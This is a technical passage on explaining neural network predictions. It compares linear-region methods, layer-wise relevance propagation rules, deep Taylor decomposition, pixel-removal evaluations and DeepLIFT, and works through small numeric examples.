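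An example with a single feature shows how large the error can be. Suppose a first-layer unit multiplies the feature by 10, and a second-layer unit subtracts 5 from the result. For an input of 1, the pre-activations are 10 and 5. Barua and colleagues' formula gives distances of 10/10 = 1 and 5/1 = 5, so a change of 0.6 appears safe, but the second unit switches off when the input falls to 0.5. Lee and colleagues' formula gives the correct distance, 5/10 = 0.5. When the first-layer weights are small, Barua and colleagues' formula instead makes regions look smaller than they are.

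The 26.7 percent for one hidden layer is therefore based on distances between inputs, but the 23.3 and 6.7 percent are not. Deeper networks may well have smaller regions, but these percentages can't establish that.

The formula also loses accuracy only gradually when an input leaves its region. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously, so the error is zero at the boundary and grows from there. In the small network, increasing the second feature from 2 to 2.5 raises the error from 0 to 0.5. Barua and colleagues measure how often inputs would leave their regions but not how large the errors would be. Viaña addresses the size of the errors with scatter plots but gives no numerical values for it.

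### How many regions a network uses

The number of possible masks doubles with every unit, so a network with 28 hidden units has up to 268 million of them. Barua and colleagues counted only the regions that contained at least one training sample. They compared a network with one hidden layer of 8 units, one with layers of 8 and 4, and one with layers of 16, 8 and 4:

| Dataset | Features | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers |
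|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 12 | 17 | 35 |
| Wheat seeds | 7 | 26 | 33 | 52 |
| Phone motion sensors | 6 | 66 | 116 | 1,226 |
| Diabetes survey | 16 | 14 | 30 | 1,456 |
| Spambase emails | 57 | 195 | 357 | 1,981 |

The large increase in the last column is not due to depth alone, because the third network also has twice as many units in its first layer.

The Spambase result shows a limit of regional explanations. The network with three hidden layers divided about 3,680 training emails among 1,981 regions, an average of fewer than two per region. The test emails fell into 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training email. The linear function is still exact for each email, but it is hardly a rule for a group of similar emails. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, networks that received the raw pixels had between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, nearly one for every image.

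Regions can be more informative on simple data. In the Iris network with two hidden layers, 90 percent of the flowers in the largest region were of the species virginica, and the prediction there depended mainly on petal length and width. In the second-largest region, 83 percent were versicolor, and sepal length mattered most. An average over all flowers would hide this difference.

The way a network is trained also affects the number of regions. Chu and colleagues trained networks to distinguish coats from pullovers in small greyscale images. Forcing the weights to be sparse and non-negative barely changed test accuracy, which was 86.7 percent with the constraint and 86.8 percent without it. In the constrained network, a single region contained more than 98 percent of the training images, so one linear function handled nearly all of them. In Barua and colleagues' experiments, standard penalties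 on weights and activations did not reliably reduce the number of regions, and one penalty sometimes increased it.

The OpenBox algorithm that Chu and colleagues published computes only the regions that contain training data, and it can add others when new inputs fall in them. Barua and colleagues instead describe it as enumerating every region and therefore needing a lot of computation. For a single input, OpenBox computes the same weights and bias as Re3. The newer work mainly adds contributions, statistics about regions and software for using them.

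### Comparisons with LIME and SHAP

Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on 600 test images from each of two pairs of clothing items. OpenBox's linear functions reproduced the network's predictions exactly, as the algebra guarantees. LIME's linear models did not, and some of their predicted probabilities were below 0 or above 1. For about half of the images, OpenBox gave the same coefficients to the image and its nearest neighbour, because both were in the same region. LIME's explanations of neighbouring images were less similar.

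In another experiment, they set the pixels with the largest coefficients to zero to test whether those pixels matter to the prediction. Removing the pixels that OpenBox selected changed the predicted probability more, on average, than removing those that LIME selected, and changed the predicted class more often. This is better evidence than exact agreement at the original image, because it measures the response to a change. However, this test used the constrained network with very few regions, which favours a method based on regions.

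Barua and colleagues looked instead at whether Re3 ranks features in the same order as LIME and SHAP. They averaged each feature's importance over the test samples and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. With three hidden layers, Re3 ranked the Iris features exactly as LIME and SHAP did. For Spambase, the correlation was 0.79 with SHAP but only 0.48 with LIME. With two hidden layers, the article's table gives a correlation of 0.80 with LIME for Iris, although the text says that the Iris rankings agreed perfectly at every depth. Iris has four features, so a correlation of 0.80 means that two neighbouring features in the ranking swapped places.

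They interpret the overall agreement as confirmation that Re3 finds the important features. Agreement is weak evidence, because Re3 and NNexplainer measure from zero and SHAP does not, so even two correct calculations can produce different rankings. The averages also provide little information about single predictions, which Re3 is mainly meant to explain.

To test stability, Barua and colleagues explained 15 samples from each dataset 50 times with different random seeds. Re3 gave identical rankings every time. The average correlation between runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.94 for SHAP and from 0.09 to 0.73 for LIME, and both were least stable on Spambase. As with NNexplainer, this repeatability is not evidence that the scores are correct.

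### Noise in the exact function

An exact linear function can be a poor guide to the network's behaviour if its region is very small. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) shows theoretically that the average distance to the nearest boundary shrinks in proportion to the number of units. In a large network, a slight change to an image can therefore switch many units, which changes the coefficients. This helps explain why the gradients that Samek and colleagues computed for successive video frames varied so erratically.

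Lee and colleagues respond by adding a training term that rewards a large distance between each training input and the nearest boundary. *Tapping into the Black Box* (Satkiewicz, 2025) keeps the trained network as it is and changes the explanation. In the usual gradient calculation, each ReLU unit multiplies the signal it passes on by 1 if it is on and by 0 if it is off. Satkiewicz replaces this hard gate, only in the backward pass, with a soft one, sigmoid(z/0.3), where z is the unit's pre-activation. The resulting coefficients, which Satkiewicz named excitation pullbacks, include part of the signal from units that are only just off and reduce the signal from units that are only just on.

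Moving the small network's input from (2, 1.99) to (2, 2.01) switches the third unit on, which changes the exact coefficient of the first feature from 3 to 2. With soft gates, the coefficient changes only from 2.51 to 2.49. But the soft coefficients no longer reproduce the output exactly. For the input (2, 1), they are 2.97 and −2.96, and with a bias term computed the same way, they give 5.97 instead of 6. Such differences can accumulate over many layers.

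Satkiewicz applied the method to three pretrained image classifiers. The ordinary gradients looked like noise, while the excitation pullbacks showed recognisable shapes related to the chosen class. Satkiewicz takes this as support for the hypothesis that a trained network approximates a simpler, hidden linear model. The pictures alone are weak evidence for this, because an image that makes sense to a person need not reflect how the network reached its prediction.

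*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025), a revised version of the same paper, adds numerical tests and a different justification. If a unit's pre-activation varies randomly among similar inputs, averaging its hard gate over those inputs gives a soft gate. The soft coefficients then approximate an average over the input's neighbourhood, rather than the exact function at one point.

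The experiments compared gradients with pullbacks on 1,000 images, using three networks, four ways of producing explanations and five measures of quality. Pullbacks did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons and worse in 7, and the other 7 were inconclusive. The clearest gains were in infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict the change in output when parts of the image change. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, switching from plain gradients to soft pullbacks lowered infidelity from 83.3 to 6.0. Results were more mixed on measures based on correlation.

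This supports the idea that scores averaged over a neighbourhood predict the effects of larger changes better than the exact function does. Satkiewicz and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and their implementation does not explicitly account for the biases. The exact function is still the correct description of how a ReLU network computes its output for one input. The soft version is a less accurate description of that computation, but it is meant to describe what happens nearby.

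## Layer-wise relevance propagation: contributions computed backward from the output

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output value among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share among the units in the layer below, and continues until it reaches the input features. NNexplainer and front-propagation work in the opposite direction, from the input to the output.

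### Contribution propagation

Landecker and colleagues published an early version of this idea in 2013 under the name contribution propagation. Their networks ended in a linear classifier, whose output is a sum of one term per unit in the last layer, and these terms served as the units' contributions. Every unit further down gets the contribution

C(i) = Σⱼ C(i | j) · C(j),

where the sum runs over the units j that receive the activation of unit i. C(j) is the contribution of unit j to the output, and C(i | j) is the fraction of unit j's activation that is due to unit i. The fractions lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for each unit j, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

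The formula for the fractions depends on what a unit computes. A unit that outputs the largest of its inputs passes its whole contribution to the input that supplied the maximum, or splits it equally among tied inputs. Other units compare their inputs with a stored pattern and output a higher value the closer the match. These units give the largest fractions to the inputs closest to their stored values.

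Fractions between 0 and 1 don't suit a unit that computes a weighted sum, because an input can lower the sum. In the small network, x₂ lowers the pre-activation of unit 1, and no positive fraction can express that.

### The basic rule

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) calls the contribution of a unit or feature its relevance, and allows it to be negative. The paper defines LRP by a conservation requirement that the relevance scores in each layer add up to the output.

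Many ways of dividing the output satisfy conservation, and some make little sense. For a linear model, one could give each feature a share of the output in proportion to the absolute value of its term. The shares would add up to the output, but they would all have the same sign as the output, even for features whose terms have the opposite sign. Bach and colleagues therefore regard conservation as a constraint on propagation rules that does not determine which rule to use.

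Their basic rule uses the weighted values from the forward pass. Let zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ be the activation of unit i times its weight into unit j, and let zⱼ be the pre-activation of unit j, which is the sum of these values plus the bias. If unit j has the score Rⱼ, it passes the amount

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

to unit i. The score of unit i is the sum of the amounts it gets from all units in the layer above.

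For the small network and the input (2, 1), the calculation has four steps:

1. The output is 6 = 8 − 2 + 0, so the hidden units get scores of 8, −2 and 0.
2. Unit 1 has a pre-activation of 4, made up of 4 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and 1 from the bias. Dividing its score of 8 in these proportions gives 8, −2 and 2.
3. Unit 2 has a pre-activation of 2, made up of 2 from x₁, 1 from x₂ and −1 from the bias. Dividing its score of −2 gives −2, −1 and 1.
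4. Unit 3 has a score of 0 and passes nothing on.

The totals are 6 for x₁, −3 for x₂ and 3 for the biases, the same as NNexplainer gives with the biases kept separate. Bach and colleagues note that the bias absorbs part of the score, which users can redistribute over the inputs if needed. In a linear-model example, they split the bias evenly among the features. Splitting it evenly at each hidden unit of the small network gives 7.5 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₂, whereas spreading the biases in proportion to the weighted values gave 9.33 and −3.33.

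### The epsilon, alpha-beta and gamma rules

The basic rule divides by the pre-activation, so the shares can become extremely large when this number is close to zero. The epsilon rule adds a small positive constant ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ.

The constant ε absorbs some of the score, so conservation no longer holds exactly. Units with small pre-activations lose the largest share. With ε = 1, a unit with a pre-activation of 4 passes on 4/5 of its score, while a unit with a pre-activation of 2 passes on only 2/3. Bach and colleagues tried ε = 0.01 and ε = 100 on a pretrained image classifier.

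The alpha-beta rule avoids the problem without losing any of the score. It separates the positive weighted values from the negative ones, so nothing cancels in either denominator:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α + β = 1.

Here zⱼ⁺ is the sum of the positive weighted values, including the bias if it is positive, and zⱼ⁻ is the corresponding sum of the negative ones. Bach and colleagues used α = 2 and β = −1 for the image classifier. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule uses only the positive values.

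The gamma rule is a compromise between the basic rule and the positive-only rule. It increases the positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ before dividing the score:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ.

The sum includes the bias, which is treated like a weight. With γ = 0 this is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the positive-only rule.

Using one rule in both layers of the small network gives the following scores for the input (2, 1):

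| Rule | Units 1 and 2 | x₁ | x₂ | Biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8, −2 | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 6.86, −1.71 | 4.34 | −1.94 | 1.94 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 6.86, −0.86 | 5.41 | −1.10 | 1.70 |
| Positive-only | 6, 0 | 4.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 12, −6 | 11.2 | −16 | 10.8 |

Each row adds up to 6 except the epsilon row, where the constant absorbs 1.66. The positive-only rule assigns the entire output to unit 1, the only unit that raised it, then splits the 6 between x₁ and the unit's bias in the ratio 4 to 1. The rule drops the negative contribution of x₂, even though increasing x₂ lowers the output.

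The alpha-beta rule has the opposite effect, making x₂ the most important feature. In unit 1, x₂ supplies the only negative weighted value, −1, compared with positive values of 5. The rule still gives x₂ a share of −12, as large as the unit's whole score, because β fixes the total share of the negative values however small they are.

Two more forward passes provide a rough check of these scores. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 6 to 9, so including x₂ changes the output by −3, which matches its score under the basic rule. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 6 to 1, a difference of 5. The positive-only rule gives x₁ the closest score, 4.8, but misses the effect of x₂. The alpha-beta rule overstates both effects.

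Samek and colleagues recommend the gamma rule for the lower layers of image classifiers because it smooths the scores. In the small network, unit 3 switches on when x₂ rises from 1.99 to 2.01. This lowers the score of x₁ from 6 to 4 under the basic rule, but only from 3.45 to 3.40 under the gamma rule with γ = 1. At x₂ = 2.01, the pre-activation of unit 3 is just 0.01, the sum of −2 and 2.01. The basic rule divides by 0.01. The gamma rule doubles the positive value and divides by 2.02 instead, so unit 3 has almost no effect on the scores.

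### The deep Taylor justification

The rules above look arbitrary without a reason to prefer one over another. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) offered a way to derive them. Deep Taylor decomposition finds a separate root point for each unit, which takes only simple algebra, instead of searching for one nearby input at which the whole network outputs zero.

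The method treats the score of a unit as a constant times its activation. A root point is a set of input values for which the unit's pre-activation is zero. Each input's share is then proportional to its weight times the difference between its actual value and its value at the root point. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, summarise the derivation. Starting from the actual values and moving in a direction v until the pre-activation reaches zero gives the rule

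Rᵢ←ⱼ = wᵢⱼvᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢⱼvᵢ · Rⱼ.

Different directions produce different rules. Unit 1 computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 1, which is 4 for the input (2, 1), and three directions divide this 4 as follows:

| Direction of movement | Rule | Root point | Shares of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs shrink in proportion | Basic, with the bias spread | (−0.67, −0.33) | 5.33, −1.33 |
| Only inputs with positive weights shrink | Positive-only | (0, 1) | 4, 0 |
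| Shortest path to a root | Squared weights | (0.4, 1.8) | 3.2, 0.8 |

The gamma rule also fits this scheme. Its direction shrinks all the inputs but moves faster along those with positive weights.

The original criterion for choosing among these directions was that the root point should be a possible input for the unit. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a root such as (−0.67, −0.33) cannot occur in a hidden layer. The positive-only rule always has a nonnegative root, so it was recommended for hidden layers. The squared-weight rule was recommended for input features that can take any value.

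This criterion still leaves many possible roots, and the choice among them can change the sign of a contribution. In the table, the share of x₂ is negative, zero or positive depending on the direction. It is positive for the shortest path to a root because that path increases x₂ from 1 to 1.8, so the actual value is lower than the value at the root.

Sixt and Landgraf raise more basic objections. A linear approximation of a ReLU network is exact only within a linear region, so the root point has to lie in the same region as the input. They prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the area in which valid roots can lie, and the rules contain nothing to keep the roots inside that area. They tested this by computing the roots for 1,000 random inputs to a network with three layers of ten units and random weights. All four rules they tried produced some roots where the network's gradient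 differed from its gradient at the input. At some roots the output was exactly the same as for the input, so those roots cannot explain the output.

They also show that if the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the theory gives just the gradient times the distance from the root. If the root points move with the input, their own derivatives enter the scores, and a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation. Shapley values, by contrast, follow uniquely from a set of conditions.

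An untrained network is enough for a counterexample, but it does not show how often roots leave their regions in trained networks. Sixt and Landgraf expect the problem to be worse in deeper networks, which can have far more regions. The rules can still be useful. The gamma rule, for example, smooths the scores whether or not the Taylor argument holds. But deep Taylor decomposition does not guarantee that a particular set of scores is correct.

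### Why NNexplainer and the basic rule agree

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the epsilon rule is a modified form of gradient × input when ε is small enough to ignore. The proof works backward through the network. Suppose the score of unit j is its activation times some multiplier, Rⱼ = aⱼmⱼ. This is true of the output unit, where the multiplier is 1. The basic rule then gives unit i the score

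Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼmⱼ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ / zⱼ) · mⱼ.

So the score of unit i is also its activation times a multiplier, and the same step applies to every layer down to the input. Back-propagation computes derivatives with the same formula, except that it uses the slope of the activation function at zⱼ where LRP uses the ratio aⱼ/zⱼ.

In a network without biases, this ratio is NNexplainer's transformation rate. Both methods then multiply the same weights and ratios along each path from a feature to the output and add up the products. NNexplainer starts from the input and LRP from the output, but the order does not affect the product, so NNexplainer gives exactly the scores that LRP's basic rule gave ten years earlier.

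When the network has biases, the two methods agree only if the transformation rate divides by the full pre-activation, because the basic rule does not spread the biases over the features. NNexplainer explains every output at once. LRP runs backward from one chosen output, so it explains only that output, but it also gives the contribution of every hidden unit to it.

For ReLU and leaky ReLU units, the ratio equals the slope, so the scores equal gradient × input. Front-propagation and Re3 then produce these contributions too. Evidence for or against one of these methods in a ReLU network therefore applies to the others, provided they leave the biases out of the features' scores.

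The basic rule no longer agrees with gradient × input when the activation function is curved. For example, the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off at −1 and 1, turns a pre-activation of 2 into an activation of 0.96. The ratio of activation to pre-activation is 0.48, but the slope at 2 is only 0.07. The ratio equals the average slope between 0 and 2, so the basic rule gives more credit than gradient × input to the features that drove the unit close to its maximum. This seems reasonable, since those features produced most of the activation.

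Sigmoid and softplus do not output zero for a pre-activation of zero, so the ratio of activation to pre-activation can become very large. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, computes ln(1 + eᶻ). For a pre-activation of 0.01, its activation is 0.70, so the ratio is about 70, while the slope is about 0.5. As the pre-activation approaches zero, only ε limits the ratio. In a network with these activations and no biases, NNexplainer still matches the basic rule, but both can give enormous scores to a few features. Ancona and colleagues saw this problem on handwritten digits, where the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful contributions for networks with sigmoid or softplus units. Bach and colleagues had motivated the rule with the hyperbolic tangent and ReLU, which both output zero for an input of zero.

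### Mixing rules and choosing a starting score

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same result as gradient × input, so it has the same noise as the gradient. The positive-only rule is less noisy but discards evidence against a class. Users therefore often apply one rule to the layers near the output and another to the layers near the input.

Sixt and Landgraf describe a combination of rules that Kohlbrenner and colleagues introduced in 2020 for image classifiers. It uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers at the top and the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers below. When every layer used the positive-only rule, the explanation hardly depended on which class it was for, a problem the combination removed.

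The small network shows why. With the basic rule at the output and the positive-only rule in the hidden layer, the contributions are 5.07 for x₁, −0.67 for x₂ and 1.6 for the biases. The negative score comes from unit 2, which lowers the output, since the positive-only rule can pass negative scores down but not create them.

Sixt and Landgraf object that the combination remains insensitive to the later convolutional layers. If the last of these layers has an 8 × 8 grid of positions, the basic rule can only strengthen or weaken the explanation in each cell. The positive-only rule determines the pattern within each cell. Randomising the last layer's weights can also leave that rule's explanation unchanged.

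Other users combine the rules differently. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the epsilon rule with ε = 1 to the final classification layer of networks that analyze tissue images, and an alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers. Samek and colleagues use the gamma rule for lower convolutional layers and the basic or epsilon rule elsewhere. Layers that multiply activations together, such as the attention layers in language models, need different rules.

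Sixt and Landgraf found no principled way to choose among these mixtures. They quote advice from a 2019 overview of LRP, which is to ask the user what kind of explanation is easiest to understand. Ease of understanding is a poor criterion for faithfulness, because an explanation can be easy to understand and still misrepresent the network.

The explanation also depends on which output score is propagated backward. Samek and colleagues explain the class "passenger car" for a picture that also shows a locomotive. When they start from the logit, both vehicles get positive contributions. When they start from the log-odds, which compare the class with all others, the locomotive's contribution becomes negative, because the locomotive raises the "locomotive" logit even more than the "passenger car" logit. Both explanations can be correct, since they explain different quantities.

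### Removing pixels to test the scores

Conservation guarantees only that the scores add up to the network's output, so researchers test the individual scores by changing pixels. Changing a pixel with a high score for a class should reduce the network's output for that class.

Bach and colleagues tested layer-wise relevance propagation on MNIST with a ReLU network that classified 99.2 percent of digits correctly. They switched pixels between black and white in the test set's 1,011 threes and 983 fours. Switching the highest-scoring pixels first made the prediction for the correct digit fall quickly, while switching pixels with scores near zero had much less effect. Some high-scoring pixels were blank, such as those in the empty space on the left of a 3. Filling in that space turned the 3 into an 8.

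The test shows that the scores separate important pixels from unimportant ones on a simple task. Bach and colleagues used the basic rule without a stabiliser, which in a ReLU network is equivalent to gradient × input, so the test doesn't show that LRP improves on the gradient.

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues extended the test to photographs and compared LRP with sensitivity analysis and deconvolution. Sensitivity analysis ranks pixels by the size of the output's derivative. Deconvolution sends a signal backward through the network's filters and discards negative values on the way. The experiment used two existing classifiers and 5,040 images from each of three collections: SUN397, ILSVRC2012 and MIT Places. In each image, the researchers replaced the 100 highest-ranked regions, each 9 × 9 pixels, with random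 colours, one after another. Together, these regions covered 15.7 percent of the image.

The average drop in the class score over these steps measured heatmap quality. LRP caused the largest drop in all three collections, and the epsilon rule did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule. Deconvolution came second. Sensitivity analysis did worse than a random order on SUN397, whose images differ from those used to train the classifier. The LRP heatmaps also compressed best, to about 154 kilobytes on average, compared with 164 to 167 for deconvolution and 177 to 183 for sensitivity analysis. A small file indicates a simple heatmap, which is not evidence that the heatmap is correct.

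The comparison leaves out gradient × input, the most informative alternative. Sensitivity analysis ignores the sign of the derivative and the value of the pixel, so LRP's advantage may come largely from including them rather than from its propagation rules. Patches of random colours also look unlike anything in the training data, so the patches themselves may cause part of the drop.

In their later review, Samek and colleagues reduced this problem by filling the removed pixels with colours estimated from the surroundings. They compared three methods on the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50: a mixture of LRP rules; occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and measures the change in output; and Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. All three did much better than removing pixels in a random order.

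With Integrated Gradients, the class score fell by far the most steeply at first, then levelled off. After 10 percent of the pixels were removed, a picture of a dog had lost most of its class score but looked almost intact to a person. Samek and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients had found the pixels the network was most sensitive to, but not the whole pattern it used. LRP and occlusion removed the evidence more steadily. LRP also did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which Samek and colleagues attribute to VGG-16's simpler structure. Several of the researchers who made these comparisons had helped develop LRP, so independent tests carry extra weight.

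Ancona and colleagues provide a test that checks the size of the scores as well as their order. They set n randomly chosen features to zero and compared the change in output with the sum of those features' contributions. For each of many values of n, they repeated this with 100 random sets per input, computed the correlation, and averaged it over about 1,000 inputs from each dataset. In ReLU networks, the epsilon rule scored the same as gradient × input, as the proof requires. Occluding single features best predicted the effect of removing a few features. For larger sets, they recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods, including LRP, were poor at predicting even the sign of the change.

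No method can pass this test perfectly unless the model behaves linearly. In the small network with the input (2, 1), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 5, and setting x₂ to zero raises it by 3. If the features contributed 5 and −3 independently, setting both to zero would lower the output by 2. Instead, the output drops by 4, from 6 to 2, because the features interact in a way that a single number per feature cannot capture.

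### Finding evidence in the wrong place

Even imperfect scores can help a person notice that a classifier relies on the wrong part of an image. Landecker and colleagues trained a network to distinguish chairs from dalmatians in Caltech101, a standard collection of photographs. The network classified 94 percent of the test images correctly. They then examined the contributions for 60 test images and judged by eye that 5 correct classifications rested mainly on the background. They had no formal measure of when the background outweighs the object.

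Bach and colleagues saw similar patterns. Blue sky appeared to help a classifier recognise airplanes in PASCAL VOC, another collection of photographs. For a picture of a tabby cat, an ImageNet classifier used the road surface beneath the animal as evidence; the road resembled the cat's fur in colour and texture.

In the best-known case, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model to which LRP also applies. The classifier seemed to recognise horses reliably in PASCAL VOC photographs. In the heatmaps, much of the evidence lay on a source tag, a line of text in the corner naming the picture's source. Many of the horse photographs had this tag, so the classifier could score well by detecting the text. It no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag from a photograph, and it classified a car as a horse when they added the tag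 to the car's picture.

The heatmap pointed to the tag, and the edited pictures confirmed that the tag affected the prediction. Test accuracy alone could not have revealed the problem, because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags.

Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a person may miss a pattern that affects only some images. Samek and colleagues describe Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps automatically. It computes a heatmap for every image in a dataset, then blurs and rescales the heatmaps so that small differences do not affect the grouping. Each group may correspond to a different way of reaching the prediction. A person can then inspect a few examples from each group and edit the images to check whether a suspicious region affects the prediction.

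## DeepLIFT: contributions measured against a reference input

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) explains the difference between a network's output for the chosen input and its output for a reference input. Like layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), it works backward from the output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) developed it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* because the slope at a single input can miss changes that the features have already caused.

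### Saturation

A unit is saturated when its activation no longer responds to small changes in its pre-activation. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, a hidden ReLU unit takes two features and computes h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), and the output is 1 − h. The output equals the sum of the features until that sum reaches 1, then stays at 1.

For the input (1, 1), the hidden unit is off, so both derivatives are zero. Gradient × input therefore gives both features a score of zero, and so does the basic rule of LRP, which assigns the entire output to the output unit's bias. Removing one feature at a time, by setting it to zero, also gives scores of zero, because the other feature alone keeps the hidden unit off and the output at 1. But the features did cause the output, since it is 0 when both are zero.

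### The Rescale rule

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule replaces the slope of each unit with a ratio of differences, called a multiplier:

m = (a − a⁰) / (z − z⁰).

Here z and a are the unit's pre-activation and activation for the input, and z⁰ and a⁰ are the same quantities for the reference. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run a forward pass on the input and another on the reference.
2. Compute the multiplier of every hidden unit.
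3. Multiply the weights and multipliers along each path from a feature to the output, and add up the products.
4. Multiply each feature's total by the difference between its value and its reference value.

If a unit's pre-activation is almost the same for both inputs, the division is unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the slope instead. In the saturated example with the reference (0, 0), the hidden unit's pre-activation falls from 1 to −1 and its activation from 1 to 0. The multiplier is ½, so each feature gets a contribution of ½.

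For the small network and the input (2, 1), two different references give these multipliers:

| Unit | z and a for the input (2, 1) | z⁰ and a⁰ for (0, 0) | Multiplier | z⁰ and a⁰ for (1, 1) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | −1, 0 | 2/3 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

With the reference (0, 0), the paths from x₁ add up to 2·1·2 + 1·(2/3)·(−1) = 3.33. Since x₁ rose by 2, its contribution is 6.67. The paths from x₂ add up to (−1)·1·2 + 1·(2/3)·(−1) = −2.67. Since x₂ rose by 1, its contribution is also −2.67. The two contributions add up to 4, the difference between the output of 6 and the reference output of 2.

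For the same input, the basic rule of LRP gave contributions of 6 and −3 and assigned another 3 to the biases. DeepLIFT assigns nothing to the biases, because a bias is the same for the actual input and the reference and cancels out of z − z⁰. Biases still affect the contributions through the multipliers. Unit 2 has a multiplier of 2/3 rather than 1 because its bias of −1 keeps its output at zero for the first third of the rise from z⁰ to z.

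With the reference (1, 1), the reference output is 3 and the contributions are 3 and 0. The second feature contributes nothing because its value is the same in the input and the reference, even though increasing it would lower the output. Both results are correct, but one explains why the output is 6 rather than 2, and the other explains why it is 6 rather than 3.

For classifiers, Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logit rather than the probability. Suppose a sigmoid turns the logit x₁ + x₂ into a probability and both reference values are zero. With x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and x₁ gets a contribution of 0.5. With both features at 100, each gets only 0.25, although each adds twice as much to the logit as x₁ did before. When there are several classes, Shrikumar and colleagues also subtract each feature's average contribution over all classes.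 This removes contributions that raise every logit equally, which have no effect on the softmax output.

### Where the scores can still jump

Shrikumar and colleagues also designed DeepLIFT to avoid sudden jumps in contribution scores. A single ReLU unit with a weight of 1 and a bias of −10 outputs zero until its input exceeds 10. Just below 10, gradient × input assigns zero to both the input and the bias, but at 10.01 it assigns 10.01 to the input and −10 to the bias. With a reference input of zero, DeepLIFT assigns the input 0.01 at that point, which is the unit's whole output.

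However, the Rescale rule doesn't always prevent jumps. In the small network, moving the input from (2, 1.99) to (2, 2.01) switches unit 3 on. With the reference (0, 0), the contribution of x₁ drops from 6.50 to 4.50, almost the same jump as with gradient × input. This happens because unit 3's pre-activation at the reference is exactly zero, where ReLU bends, so its multiplier is 0 for any negative pre-activation and 1 for any positive one. With the reference (1, 0), where the unit's pre-activation is −1, the same move changes the contribution only from 3 to 2.99.

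This matters in practice because an all-zero reference gives every first-layer unit without a bias a pre-activation of zero.

### What RevealCancel adds

A unit's positive and negative inputs can cancel out, which hides that both were relevant. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs the smaller of two features by computing x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂). For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), the output is 1. The Rescale rule gives the hidden unit a multiplier of 1, so x₁ contributes 3 − 3 = 0 and x₂ contributes 1, even though setting either feature to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

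The RevealCancel rule treats positive and negative changes separately. Let P be the sum of the weighted changes that raise a unit's pre-activation and N the sum of those that lower it. For an activation function g, the rule credits P with

½ [g(z⁰ + P) − g(z⁰)] + ½ [g(z⁰ + N + P) − g(z⁰ + N)].

This is the effect of adding P, averaged over adding it before and after N. Swapping P and N in the formula gives the credit for N. The two credits are the Shapley values of a game with players P and N. Each feature then gets a share of the credit in proportion to its part of P or N.

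In the example, P is 3 and N is −1. The hidden unit's activation of 2 splits into 2.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂. The output is x₁ minus this activation, so x₁ contributes 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and x₂ contributes 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5.

In the small network, RevealCancel gives 6.17 and −2.17 for the input (2, 1) and the reference (0, 0). These are closer to the exact Shapley values, 6 and −2, than the Rescale rule's results are. The remaining difference comes from unit 2, where the contributions of both features have the same sign. RevealCancel combines them into a single P, whereas exact Shapley values are computed from each feature separately. RevealCancel also removes the jump described above, since the contribution of x₁ changes only from 4.52 to 4.49 when unit 3 switches on.

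The disadvantage is that RevealCancel can credit features through a unit whose activation did not change. Unit 3's activation is zero for both (2, 1) and (0, 0), but the rule credits −0.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂ through it. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer the Rescale rule when the input to an inactive unit is probably noise.

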